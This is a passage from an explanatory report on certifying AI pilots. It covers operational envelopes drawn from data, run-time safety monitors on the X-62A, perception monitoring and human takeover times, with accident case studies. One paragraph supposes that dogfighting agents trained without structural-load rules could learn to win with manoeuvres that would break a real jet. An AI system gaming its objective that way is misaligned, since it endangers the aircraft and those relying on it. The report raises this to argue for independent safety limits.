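Christensen and colleagues tried this on two simplified collision-avoidance systems whose envelopes were already known. One advises an aircraft to climb or descend, and the other to turn left or right. They used 622,110 anchors for the first and 385,925 for the second, then scored a million test states for each. More than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the known envelope. The test was fairly easy, because the known envelopes were plain boxes and the anchors came from inside them, so a region that stays close to the anchors could hardly extend far outside.

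The more informative result is that the method left out much of both known envelopes. At the threshold for a 10% budget, it recognised only 59% of the test states inside the first envelope and 46% of those inside the second, mainly because the recorded states did not cover large parts of the box. These gaps would give a developer a useful list of untested regions, each of which needs either more data or an exclusion in the table.

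The researchers also tested their method on an envelope with a hole in it. They made the hole by removing all states in which the other aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and no more than 8 seconds from its closest approach. They compared their method with the *convex hull*, the shape formed by stretching a skin tightly around all the anchors. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test states in the hole. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once the researchers had supplied the hole's recorded states as known exclusions.

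The choice of threshold matters a great deal when there are many parameters. On an artificial envelope with five dimensions, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepted 86% of the test points that lay outside. Thresholds chosen from held-back data excluded at least 93% of outside points in trials that included the same envelope. Some standard statistical methods ranked points as well as the new method or better. The new method's main advantage for certification is that it always gives the same answer for the same data, whatever order the data arrive in.

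In the 2023 paper, Kaakai and colleagues start with the engineers' parameters and work out how each kind of data relates to them, while in the 2026 paper, Christensen and colleagues derive the boundary from the data. The second approach finds combinations of values with no data that an engineer would miss. But it covers only the dimensions it is given, so if nobody recorded air temperature, the hot-day take-off still looks normal. Errors in the recordings also affect the envelope. If a scaling error turned a flight at 20,000 feet into one at 2,000 feet, it would become an anchor like any other, and Christensen and colleagues have not tested how well their method copes with mislabelled data. The method also can't distinguish safe flights from dangerous ones. If pilots regularly did something dangerous without an accident, their flights would put it inside the envelope.

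A developer would do best to use both, and ask for approval only where the engineers' table and the region drawn from data overlap.

### A daytime envelope for a cargo aircraft

The table below is a possible example for the parcel aircraft, whose AI pilot uses cameras to find the runway and look for other traffic. The cloud distances are the FAA's minimums for Class E airspace below 10,000 feet. The visibility limit is 5 miles, 2 more than the legal minimum. The other numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would have to justify each with tests. A dagger (†) marks conditions that a human pilot judges by eye and that the AI pilot has no directly equivalent way to judge.

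| Condition | Threshold | What measures it | If that measurement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Two named airports and a surveyed route between them | Satellite navigation, checked against motion sensors | Remote pilot takes over while the motion sensors still give a good position |
| Sun angle | At least 10° above the horizon and 25° away from the camera's line of sight on approach | Clock, position and heading | Abandon the approach; remote pilot takes over |
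| Visibility † | At least 5 statute miles | Airport sensors; cameras looking for landmarks at known distances | Treat as below the limit; remote pilot takes over |
| Distance from cloud † | 500 feet below, 1,000 feet above, 2,000 feet to the side | Lasers at the airports for the height of the cloud base; cameras elsewhere | Remote pilot takes over |
| Crosswind | At most 12 knots, or 8 on a damp runway | Wind sensor beside the runway | Use the aircraft's own wind estimate, with a limit of 8 knots |
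| Runway state † | Paved, dry or damp, with nothing on it | Report from airport staff; cameras on approach | Go to the other airport |
| Air temperature | 0 to 35°C at take-off | Probe on the aircraft | Do not take off |
| Traffic † | At most three aircraft within 5 nautical miles | Receiver for position broadcasts; cameras for aircraft that send none | Keep away from the airport; remote pilot takes over |
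| Control link | Delay under half a second, no gap longer than 3 seconds | Time stamps on the messages | Treat the link as lost and begin the fallback |
| Camera health | Two cameras and the motion sensors agree on the horizon to within 1° | A separate comparison program | Stop relying on the cameras; remote pilot takes over |

The aircraft never treats a failed measurement as a sign of good conditions, because a broken sensor would otherwise widen the envelope. If the visibility estimate disappears, for example, the aircraft behaves as though visibility were poor.

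Visibility limits are the clearest example of a rule for human pilots that doesn't transfer to an AI pilot. Three miles of visibility means that a pilot can see and identify prominent objects 3 miles away, and a person who can do that can usually also spot an aeroplane at a useful distance. A camera may pick out a hill at 5 miles but miss a small white aircraft at one mile, because the aircraft covers only a few pixels. The developer would prefer a condition such as "the software can detect a light aircraft at 2 miles", but the system can't check this in flight when no aircraft is there, because it reports no traffic whether the sky is empty or the detector has failed.

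The traffic row has a related weakness, because it limits the number of aircraft nearby but the system can only count those it has detected. An aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position and is flying where the cameras perform badly can break the limit without anyone knowing.

Information about the runway's condition comes from a person at the airport who inspects it, and the report may be an hour old when the aircraft arrives. Cameras could detect a lorry on the runway but would have more trouble telling a damp surface from one with enough standing water to affect braking.

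The crosswind row contains two limits because wind and a slippery runway make each other worse. The developer would need similar exclusions wherever the data are thin, such as for a low sun combined with a damp runway. Angles need care if the boundary comes from data, because the method of Christensen and colleagues treats bearings of −179° and +179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°. The same error could affect the direction of the sun relative to the camera.

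### Narrow or wide

Widening any limit adds something to test, so a developer has good reason to start with a narrow envelope. Ordinary aircraft rules refer to what a pilot of average skill can do, and a test pilot can judge much of this from the cockpit. For uncrewed aircraft, ASTM's *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (2025), a white paper written largely by engineers at aircraft companies, says developers may have to show systematically that the aircraft performs as required across its operating conditions. This often takes extensive simulation as well as flight tests.

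A narrower envelope means the aircraft can fly less often and leaves the envelope more often when it does fly. Suppose the two airports are at 52° north, near Berlin's latitude. If the sun must be at least 10° above the horizon, the aircraft can fly for about four hours around noon in midwinter. If the developer raises that limit to 20° to avoid testing in long shadows, the aircraft cannot fly for about eleven weeks in winter.

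The operator knows those weeks in advance because the sun's position is predictable, so a strict limit on it rules out some flights but should cause few takeovers in the air. Visibility, traffic and the control link can all change within minutes, so a strict limit on any of them will cause more envelope exits in flight. Each exit hands the aircraft to a remote pilot, often just as conditions are getting worse. It therefore makes sense to set strict limits on conditions the operator can predict and looser ones on those it can't.

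The operator can also set one limit for departure and a looser one for flight. If the aircraft takes off only when the forecast visibility is at least 8 miles, but keeps flying down to 5, the operator will cancel some flights that would have gone well, and the aircraft will leave its envelope less often on the rest.

Training the model on a wider range than the one it is approved for also eases the trade-off. Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's envelope to be larger than the system's, to make the model more robust, and Bougacha et al. label their runway images as inside the envelope or in an extended version of it. If the parcel aircraft's model has trained on images down to 3 miles of visibility, a late reaction at the 5-mile limit doesn't immediately expose it to images unlike those it trained on. The extra data cost money, and the developer may be tempted to ask for approval of the wider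 range too, which would use up the margin.

None of this helps with a condition that the aircraft can't measure. Werner and colleagues note that some parameters, such as the weather in a camera image, may be recorded only while developers collect the data. Developers can use instruments on the ground to label every training picture with the visibility at the time, but the aircraft doesn't get that label in flight. Between the two airports, where there are no ground instruments, the operator can install some, rely on a forecast with a generous margin, or have the aircraft estimate visibility from its cameras, whose images the haze degrades.

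## How does a system detect that it is leaving its envelope?

Some pilots without an instrument rating fly into cloud even though their licence doesn't allow it. Most of the resulting accidents are fatal, while most light-aircraft accidents overall are not. Pilots can break the rule without setting out to, because visibility may fall gradually and someone who would never have taken off in such weather may carry on when home is only twenty minutes away.

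Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), and high g-forces can leave a pilot disoriented or unconscious. The US Air Force gave the F-16 a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When the system predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the system has saved a number of lives.

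An AI pilot needs a comparable system for its operational envelope, separate from the AI pilot itself, because a fault that takes the software outside its envelope could also stop it from detecting that it has left.

### An untrusted controller and a trusted one

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force testers, recommends *run-time assurance* for flying unverified software. Suppose a neural network flies the aircraft and the limit is a minimum altitude. Several times a second, the network issues a command to pitch or roll. A *run-time monitor*, a separate and much simpler program, checks the aircraft's altitude, speed and rate of descent. If the aircraft is far enough from the limit, the network's command goes through. Otherwise, a switch transfers control from the network to a trusted recovery controller, such as an ordinary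 autopilot that levels the wings and climbs. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex design, and ASTM's standard F3269 covers its use in aircraft.

With this design, the developer has to prove that the monitor detects the approaching limit in time, that the switch works, and that the recovery controller can rescue the aircraft from any state in which it might take over. The monitor, switch and controller can all be simple enough for conventional verification, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the neural network flies well. The developer can also replace the network without repeating this part of the safety case, which removes some of the "double effort" that Tate and colleagues feared after every update.

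The monitor checks the aircraft's state and ignores whether the network's behaviour was expected. Livermore and Leonard point out that unexpected behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, since the software chooses its own way to reach a goal. If the monitor stopped every surprising manoeuvre, testers would learn little about what the software can do.

The hard part is deciding where the monitor should step in. The safe boundary depends on altitude, speed, attitude and other quantities together, so it can't be set as a single number like a minimum altitude. Livermore and Leonard warn that engineers often can't specify this boundary precisely in advance.

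### The last recoverable state

A monitor that reacts only when the aircraft reaches the limit will usually react too late. An aircraft in a steep dive ten feet above its minimum altitude is still within the limit, but no controller can stop it from dropping below.

Singletary and colleagues solve this by simulating the rescue in advance. Let *x* be the aircraft's present state and *h*(*x*) its margin from the limit. For a minimum altitude, *h* is simply the height above it. The monitor predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now and continued for *T* seconds. If φ(θ, *x*) is the predicted state after θ seconds, the margin that matters is:

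*h*ᵢ(*x*) = the smaller of (a) the lowest value of *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) for θ between 0 and *T*, and (b) *h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*))

Part (a) is the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. In part (b), *h*_b is zero or more only if the manoeuvre ends somewhere the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The backup can still save the aircraft as long as *h*ᵢ is zero or more, so the monitor has to act before *h*ᵢ falls below zero, even if *h* is still well above zero.

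For example, suppose a jet with a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet is descending at 200 feet per second. The backup takes one second to respond and then accelerates the jet upwards at 32 feet per second squared. The jet loses 200 feet during the delay and another 200² ÷ (2 × 32) = 625 feet before it stops descending. The monitor must therefore trigger the backup by 19,525 feet. At 19,000 feet the jet is 300 feet above the limit, but this backup can no longer stop it from descending past the limit.

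A gentler backup with half the upward acceleration would need 1,450 feet instead of 825. The usable part of the envelope therefore depends on how well the backup can recover the aircraft. A developer with a gentle backup has to accept earlier interventions, many of them on flights where the AI pilot would have levelled off by itself.

### Machine-learned agents in an F-16

The best-known use of this approach with machine-learned pilots is on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The US Air Force Test Pilot School had used it for more than twenty years to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so the jet already had a way to fly safely under unfamiliar control software. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the jet's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental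 software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

In 2022 the Air Force upgraded the jet's computers to run machine-learned software but left the safety trips unchanged. Calspan, which makes the simulation system, says it runs alongside the original flight control computer rather than replacing it. The safety pilot can therefore shut off everything experimental and fly an ordinary F-16. Before any AI flew the jet, the school made test flights to check that the upgrade hadn't broken this arrangement, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using*.

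The safety pilot sits in the back and must be an F-16 instructor with special training on this aircraft. Only three people were qualified in late 2022. On a typical flight, the pilot takes the jet to the right altitude and speed and engages a simulated version of the F-16's controls. The person in the front seat then loads an AI agent from a tablet and presses a button to give it control.

The agents in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA) Air Combat Evolution programme learned dogfighting through "billions" of simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that these simulations at first had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that developers added them before the live flights. Until then, an agent could have learned to win with turns that would break a real jet. Even with the new rules, it made sense for an independent system to enforce the same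 limits.

The agents first flew the jet in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By 16 December, they had made about eight flights, and agents from a separate Air Force programme had made about six. I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* reports that AI agents flew the jet for more than 17 hours that month. DARPA's programme manager told Breaking Defense that there were no "major problems", but that the results differed in some ways from the simulations.

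In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the test pilot school's deputy commandant as saying that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. A safety pilot who needs a few tenths of a second just to react could hardly be the main protection. Shield AI supplied some of the agents, and its *Autonomy for the World* mentions strict "knock-it-off" criteria for ending an engagement, including a minimum altitude.

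### How much the record proves

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives official totals of 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the 21 flights came before the dogfights, so the real total may be higher. If the official totals are right, the developers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The flights are therefore weak evidence about any single version of the AI pilot, but better evidence for the safety trips, which stayed the same while the AI pilot changed.

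Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and DARPA's programme manager said they didn't have to take control on the earlier flights either. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover safety trips, which are automatic, and the official announcement doesn't give the number of trips. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether the agents stayed well within the limits or kept reaching them.

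Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". Because of this delay, a monitor has to act before the last recoverable state. Gray also said that every AI test flight had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He helped run the tests, so his judgement is not independent, but it is reasonable for the hazards that the 200 limits cover.

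Those limits protect the flight envelope, but they don't establish whether the agent has good judgement, follows the rules of an exercise, or is flying in weather that suits its sensors. DefenseScoop reports that the team separately trained and tested the agents to follow combat training rules, keep out of weapons zones and check that their line of fire was clear. Prince, in *The AI Test Force*, quotes the school's commandant as saying that testers checked this compliance in simulation and in the air. This training and testing gives some reason to expect good behaviour, but it isn't the same as an independent monitor that enforces each rule in flight.

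The flights also didn't demand much perception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the teams prepared for flight with a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that earlier autonomy tests on the jet relied more on simulated information about targets. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel project tested improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Those limits are closer to an operational envelope than a limit on wing loading is.

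### A boundary in the sky

Singletary and colleagues had already enforced one operational condition on the X-62A, the area where it may fly. In September 2024, their system, Guardrails, completed 14 test points over five flights while a human pilot tried to break its limits.

Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup controller's instead of switching abruptly between them. While *h*ᵢ is positive, the backup's share is λ = exp(−β*h*ᵢ), which rises from near 0 far from the boundary, where the pilot has nearly full control, to 1 at the boundary, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how sharply λ rises near the boundary. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

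In one test, the pilot flew straight at an invisible wall, or *geofence*. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the wall and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards it. In another, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the jet stayed between them.

The g-force limit held less well. The researchers set a maximum of 4 g, and the jet exceeded it by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than their model assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude floor as control shifted between pilot and backup, and it lost speed rapidly in some tests because Guardrails had no limit to prevent that. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft that flies without wind, so the developer of a real aircraft needs an extra margin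 for everything the model leaves out.

A human pilot provided the unsafe commands in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system that supervised a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The source of the commands makes little mathematical difference, since Guardrails requires only the aircraft's state and the boundary's location.

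The same method could keep an AI pilot out of cloud if the cloud's exact position were known. A geofence is a line in a database, and satellite navigation gives the aircraft's distance from it. But software may have to find the edge of a cloud in a camera image, and it can get this wrong.

### Checking what a neural network sees

Ordinary safety monitors assume that the aircraft or vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, why this fails when perception relies on machine learning. A factory robot can avoid people by comparing its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. But a car that should stop for a pedestrian and only slow down for another vehicle has to tell them apart. A laser reading alone doesn't do this,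 and a camera needs a neural network to interpret its image, so the monitor depends on the same kind of software it was supposed to check.

*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs that differ from the training data. It may compare the images themselves or the patterns they produce inside the network. In the earlier parcel aircraft example, a detector might raise an alarm when haze makes the runway look unlike any in the training images. But an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. A newly painted hangar could trigger the same alarm even though the network still locates the runway correctly.

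Models can also misclassify familiar images. Ferreira and colleagues cite a top accuracy of about 91% on ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark whose test pictures resemble the training pictures. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss the best model's errors on the other 9% or so, because those pictures are not unusual. Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches, which is more relevant to safety than how many strange images it flags.

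*Uncertainty estimates* address this more directly by estimating how likely the network is to be wrong. The simplest measure is the network's own confidence score, but networks can be wrong with high confidence. The problem is worst when the right answer isn't among the options. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a road-scene network with no category for dogs, which can't correctly label a dog crossing the road, however clear the image is. A better network could return no answer, but the aircraft or car would still need a safe response that doesn't depend on identifying the object.

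*Consistency checks* compare the network's answer with other evidence. The parcel aircraft's two cameras and its motion sensors should agree on the horizon to within 1°, and a runway that appears in one frame shouldn't vanish in the next. Such checks work well if a single camera fails, but badly if haze affects both cameras in the same way, because both can then give the same wrong answer. A check against a different kind of sensor is stronger, provided the weather doesn't degrade that sensor too.

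### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can fail by missing a real exit from the envelope or by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Christensen and colleagues drew a boundary from recorded data that left out roughly half of each known envelope. If used as an in-flight monitor, it would have raised false alarms in all of those permitted states. Real flights would probably trigger fewer false alarms than this fraction suggests, because they would mostly stay near the recorded states.

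Even a much better monitor could raise mostly false alarms in service. Suppose one flight in 50 leaves the envelope, and the monitor catches 95% of those exits but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other flights. Out of 1,000 flights, 20 leave the envelope, and the monitor catches 19. It also raises 49 false alarms on the other 980. Only 19 of its 68 alarms are real, so a remote pilot who has just answered two false alarms may be slow to believe the next one.

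The developer can reduce brief false alarms by requiring several consecutive alarms before the system responds. If the monitor checks twice a second and wrongly raises an alarm on one check in 1,000, it produces about seven false alarms per hour. Requiring three consecutive alarms would nearly eliminate these if the errors were independent, but would delay the response to a real problem by one second. However, successive camera images are almost identical, so a false alarm on one check will often repeat on the next two.

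Adding a second monitor and acting on an alarm from either one reduces missed exits but increases false alarms. If each misses 10% of exits and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If each raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary flights, together they do so on nearly 10%. But if thick haze causes both to miss an exit, the second monitor adds almost nothing in the conditions where the aircraft needs it most. The developer should therefore measure misses separately for each cause, such as haze, glare and a dirty lens, because a good average can hide a cause that the monitors nearly always miss.

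### How far ahead the monitor must look

A correct alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers 61.7 metres per second, so it flies the legal minimum visibility distance of 3 statute miles (4.83 kilometres) in about 78 seconds. If the human needs 60 seconds to take over safely, the aircraft travels 3.7 kilometres in that time, so the monitor must predict conditions at least that far ahead.

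The human then needs room to turn back. The radius of a level turn is *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 120 knots and 30° of bank, the radius is about 670 metres. The parcel aircraft also has to stay 2,000 feet to the side of any cloud, and its monitor might take five seconds to confirm an alarm. The full budget for a bank of cloud straight ahead is then:

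| Step | Distance used |
|---|---|
| Monitor confirms the alarm (5 seconds) | 0.31 km |
| Human takes over (60 seconds) | 3.70 km |
| Aircraft turns back at 30° of bank | 0.67 km |
| Required distance from cloud | 0.61 km |
| **Total** | **5.29 km (about 3.3 statute miles)** |

An aircraft that can see only 3 miles doesn't have enough room. The parcel aircraft's 5-mile visibility limit leaves about 2.8 kilometres, or 45 seconds, to spare if the cameras can detect the cloud at 5 miles. A pale cloud behind haze may be much harder to detect than the prominent objects that define visibility.

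The aircraft needs far less warning if it turns back by itself and hands over afterwards. Without the 60-second wait, the total distance falls to 1.6 kilometres, or about one mile. The X-62A's safety trips similarly stabilise the jet before handing it to the safety pilot. The machine must be able to make the turn safely without the human, but the human then receives an aircraft that is in clear air and flying away from the problem.

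The monitor has to predict how visibility will change, because haze has no edge to measure a distance from. Suppose visibility along the route is falling by one mile every five minutes. To give 60 seconds of warning before visibility reaches 5 miles, the monitor must raise the alarm at 5.2 miles. If its estimates can be wrong by up to half a mile either way, it must raise the alarm when the estimate falls to 5.7 miles. Sometimes the true visibility will then be 6.2 miles, and the aircraft will turn back with more than a mile to spare. A more accurate visibility sensor would reduce the number of abandoned flights.

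Some dangers give less than 60 seconds of warning. If the AI pilot's aircraft and a light aircraft approach head-on at 120 knots each, they close at 240 knots, and a camera that detects the other aircraft at 2 statute miles gives 26 seconds of warning. A camera can also fail instantly, without any earlier sign for the monitor to detect. The AI pilot must therefore be able to avoid other aircraft and to keep flying without the camera until a human has control. A plan that relies on human takeover works only for conditions that worsen slowly enough for the monitor to predict them.

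## How quickly and how well can a human take over?

The warning budget for the parcel aircraft gave its remote pilot 60 seconds to take over. In that time, the pilot has to notice the alarm, take hold of the controls, work out what is happening, and then do the right thing. A reaction time measured only until the pilot touches the controls covers just the first two steps.

### From the alarm to the right action

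Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, timed these steps separately on a test track near Gothenburg. Their 48 participants, all Volvo employees, drove behind another car for 30 minutes. Fifteen used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance but leaves the steering to the driver. The other 33 were allowed to read or use a phone and believed that the car was driving itself, but a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. The car in front then swerved away, revealing a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead. The 33 had received a request to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before they would have reached it.

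| Average time after the request | Request at 9 seconds | Request at 18 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First glance at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes settled on the road | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

The early request hardly changed how quickly drivers noticed it or took control of the car, but it did help them understand the situation. The balloon car was briefly visible from the top of a hill, and 12 of the 16 drivers with the early request spotted it before the car in front moved, compared with 6 of the 17 with the late one. The early group also began steering away 0.7 seconds sooner, and their peak sideways acceleration was about 40% lower. Nobody in any group crashed.

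Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same obstacle in which about a third of the drivers crashed. The drivers had spent half an hour supervising a driver-assistance system that made almost no mistakes, and they got no warning. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A takeover request makes it clear that the driver has to act, which is a good reason to want one even when the human is supposed to be watching.

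The risk of a collision can keep rising after a human takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, using driver-assistance systems that the drivers had to supervise. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was catching up with the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

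Some of this is physics, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The figures also don't show that the drivers did worse than the system would have. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had started to act before the system disengaged. Someone who had been reading a newspaper would be less prepared to take over.

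### The average driver and the slow one

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, so a designer could easily consider a five-second allowance cautious.

Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and Zhang and colleagues think people take longer largely because they have time to check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. A short time may just mean the driver faced an emergency, and some of the fastest responses in the literature involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

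Other influences are easier for a designer to control. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a request they could hear or feel than to one that appeared only on a screen, although few studies tested this. People were also about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. Most of the studies tested each participant under several conditions, so their averages probably understate how long a first takeover takes, and the first takeover matters most in service. Only five of the studies used a real car.

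A design has to allow for slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to take over in a simulator when nothing was wrong, both while watching the road and while reading a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and Stanton urged designers to accommodate the full range instead of the mean or median. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the participants almost certainly expected them, whereas a remote pilot might wait weeks for one.

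Even these ranges leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues found that participants sometimes failed to react at all, and that the published averages excluded these cases. They also warn that accidents may depend on responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. An experiment with 20 or 30 alert volunteers can't measure how often such responses occur.

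The countdown experiment gives a rough check on the parcel aircraft's 60 seconds. Its drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues used a lognormal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side, for their own data. If takeover times here follow the same kind of curve, about one takeover in 100 would take more than 51 seconds, and about one in 300 more than 60. If one flight in 50 leaves its envelope, the remote pilot would be late roughly once in 15,000 flights. Late takeovers could be considerably more frequent than that, because the countdown probably made the slowest drivers respond sooner and people in an experiment are unusually attentive.

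All these times end at the driver's first deliberate action. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, therefore divide the available time into the takeover time and a buffer for dealing with the situation. They subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that earlier studies had recommended, which left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

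Liang and colleagues want the system to predict each driver's takeover time from cues such as gaze, hand position and traffic, and to set the time budget accordingly. This makes more sense than giving every driver seven seconds, which has been a common choice in experiments. But the prediction would have to work for unusual drivers, such as the one in Pipkorn's experiment who had both feet up on the seat.

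### Surprise in the cockpit

Airline pilots train for takeovers far more than drivers do, and training helps most when the emergency resembles the exercise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with stalls, wind shear and engine failures. The pilots handled these events well when they came in the form used in training, but responded more slowly and much less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly.

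In one extreme case, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 took the controls at once but never understood the situation. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, according to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
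|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | A co-pilot announces that he has the controls, and soon raises the nose |
| About 10 seconds | The other co-pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns from his rest; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

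The original fault lasted about a minute at most. A pilot who had held the normal pitch and power would probably have had a flyable aircraft and working speed displays soon afterwards. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the stall warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

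By the usual measure, the co-pilot's takeover time was excellent.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents raise a different problem, because Boeing's safety assessment relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond. The aircraft's MCAS software adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling, and it used only one sensor at a time. According to the 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

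The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in 2019 why testing had not shown the assumption to be wrong. Boeing's simulator sessions reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In both accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to identify one problem while several alarms were going off, most of them misleading.

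On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the captain countered the aircraft's nose-down movements more than 20 times. Indonesian investigators found that he then handed control to the first officer, who corrected them less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain had been responding more or less correctly without knowing what was causing the movements, so he couldn't tell the first officer anything useful about them.

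The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, did identify the faulty system. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, MCAS first moved the stabilizer at 05:40:00 and did so again at 05:40:20, and the first officer called for the electric trim to be cut off at 05:40:35. The crew diagnosed the problem respectably amid so many alarms, but the 35 seconds they took was almost nine times as long as Boeing had assumed. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to trim it by hand. The recording shows electric trim inputs again at 05:43:11. Nine seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed within a minute.

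The 737 MAX pilots were already flying by hand, so these weren't strictly takeovers, but the lesson for testing still applies to an AI pilot. If haze blocks the parcel aircraft's cameras, the remote pilot may get alarms for visibility, camera health and traffic detection within a few seconds of each other, so a trial with only one alarm would test a much easier takeover.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore handles the hardest cases, with less practice because the machine does the ordinary work.

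Operators also lack context. Bainbridge noted that people in process plants came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot who has been steering for an hour has a similar feel for the wind, the aircraft and the traffic. Someone who takes over at that point has to build it up from the displays while flying.

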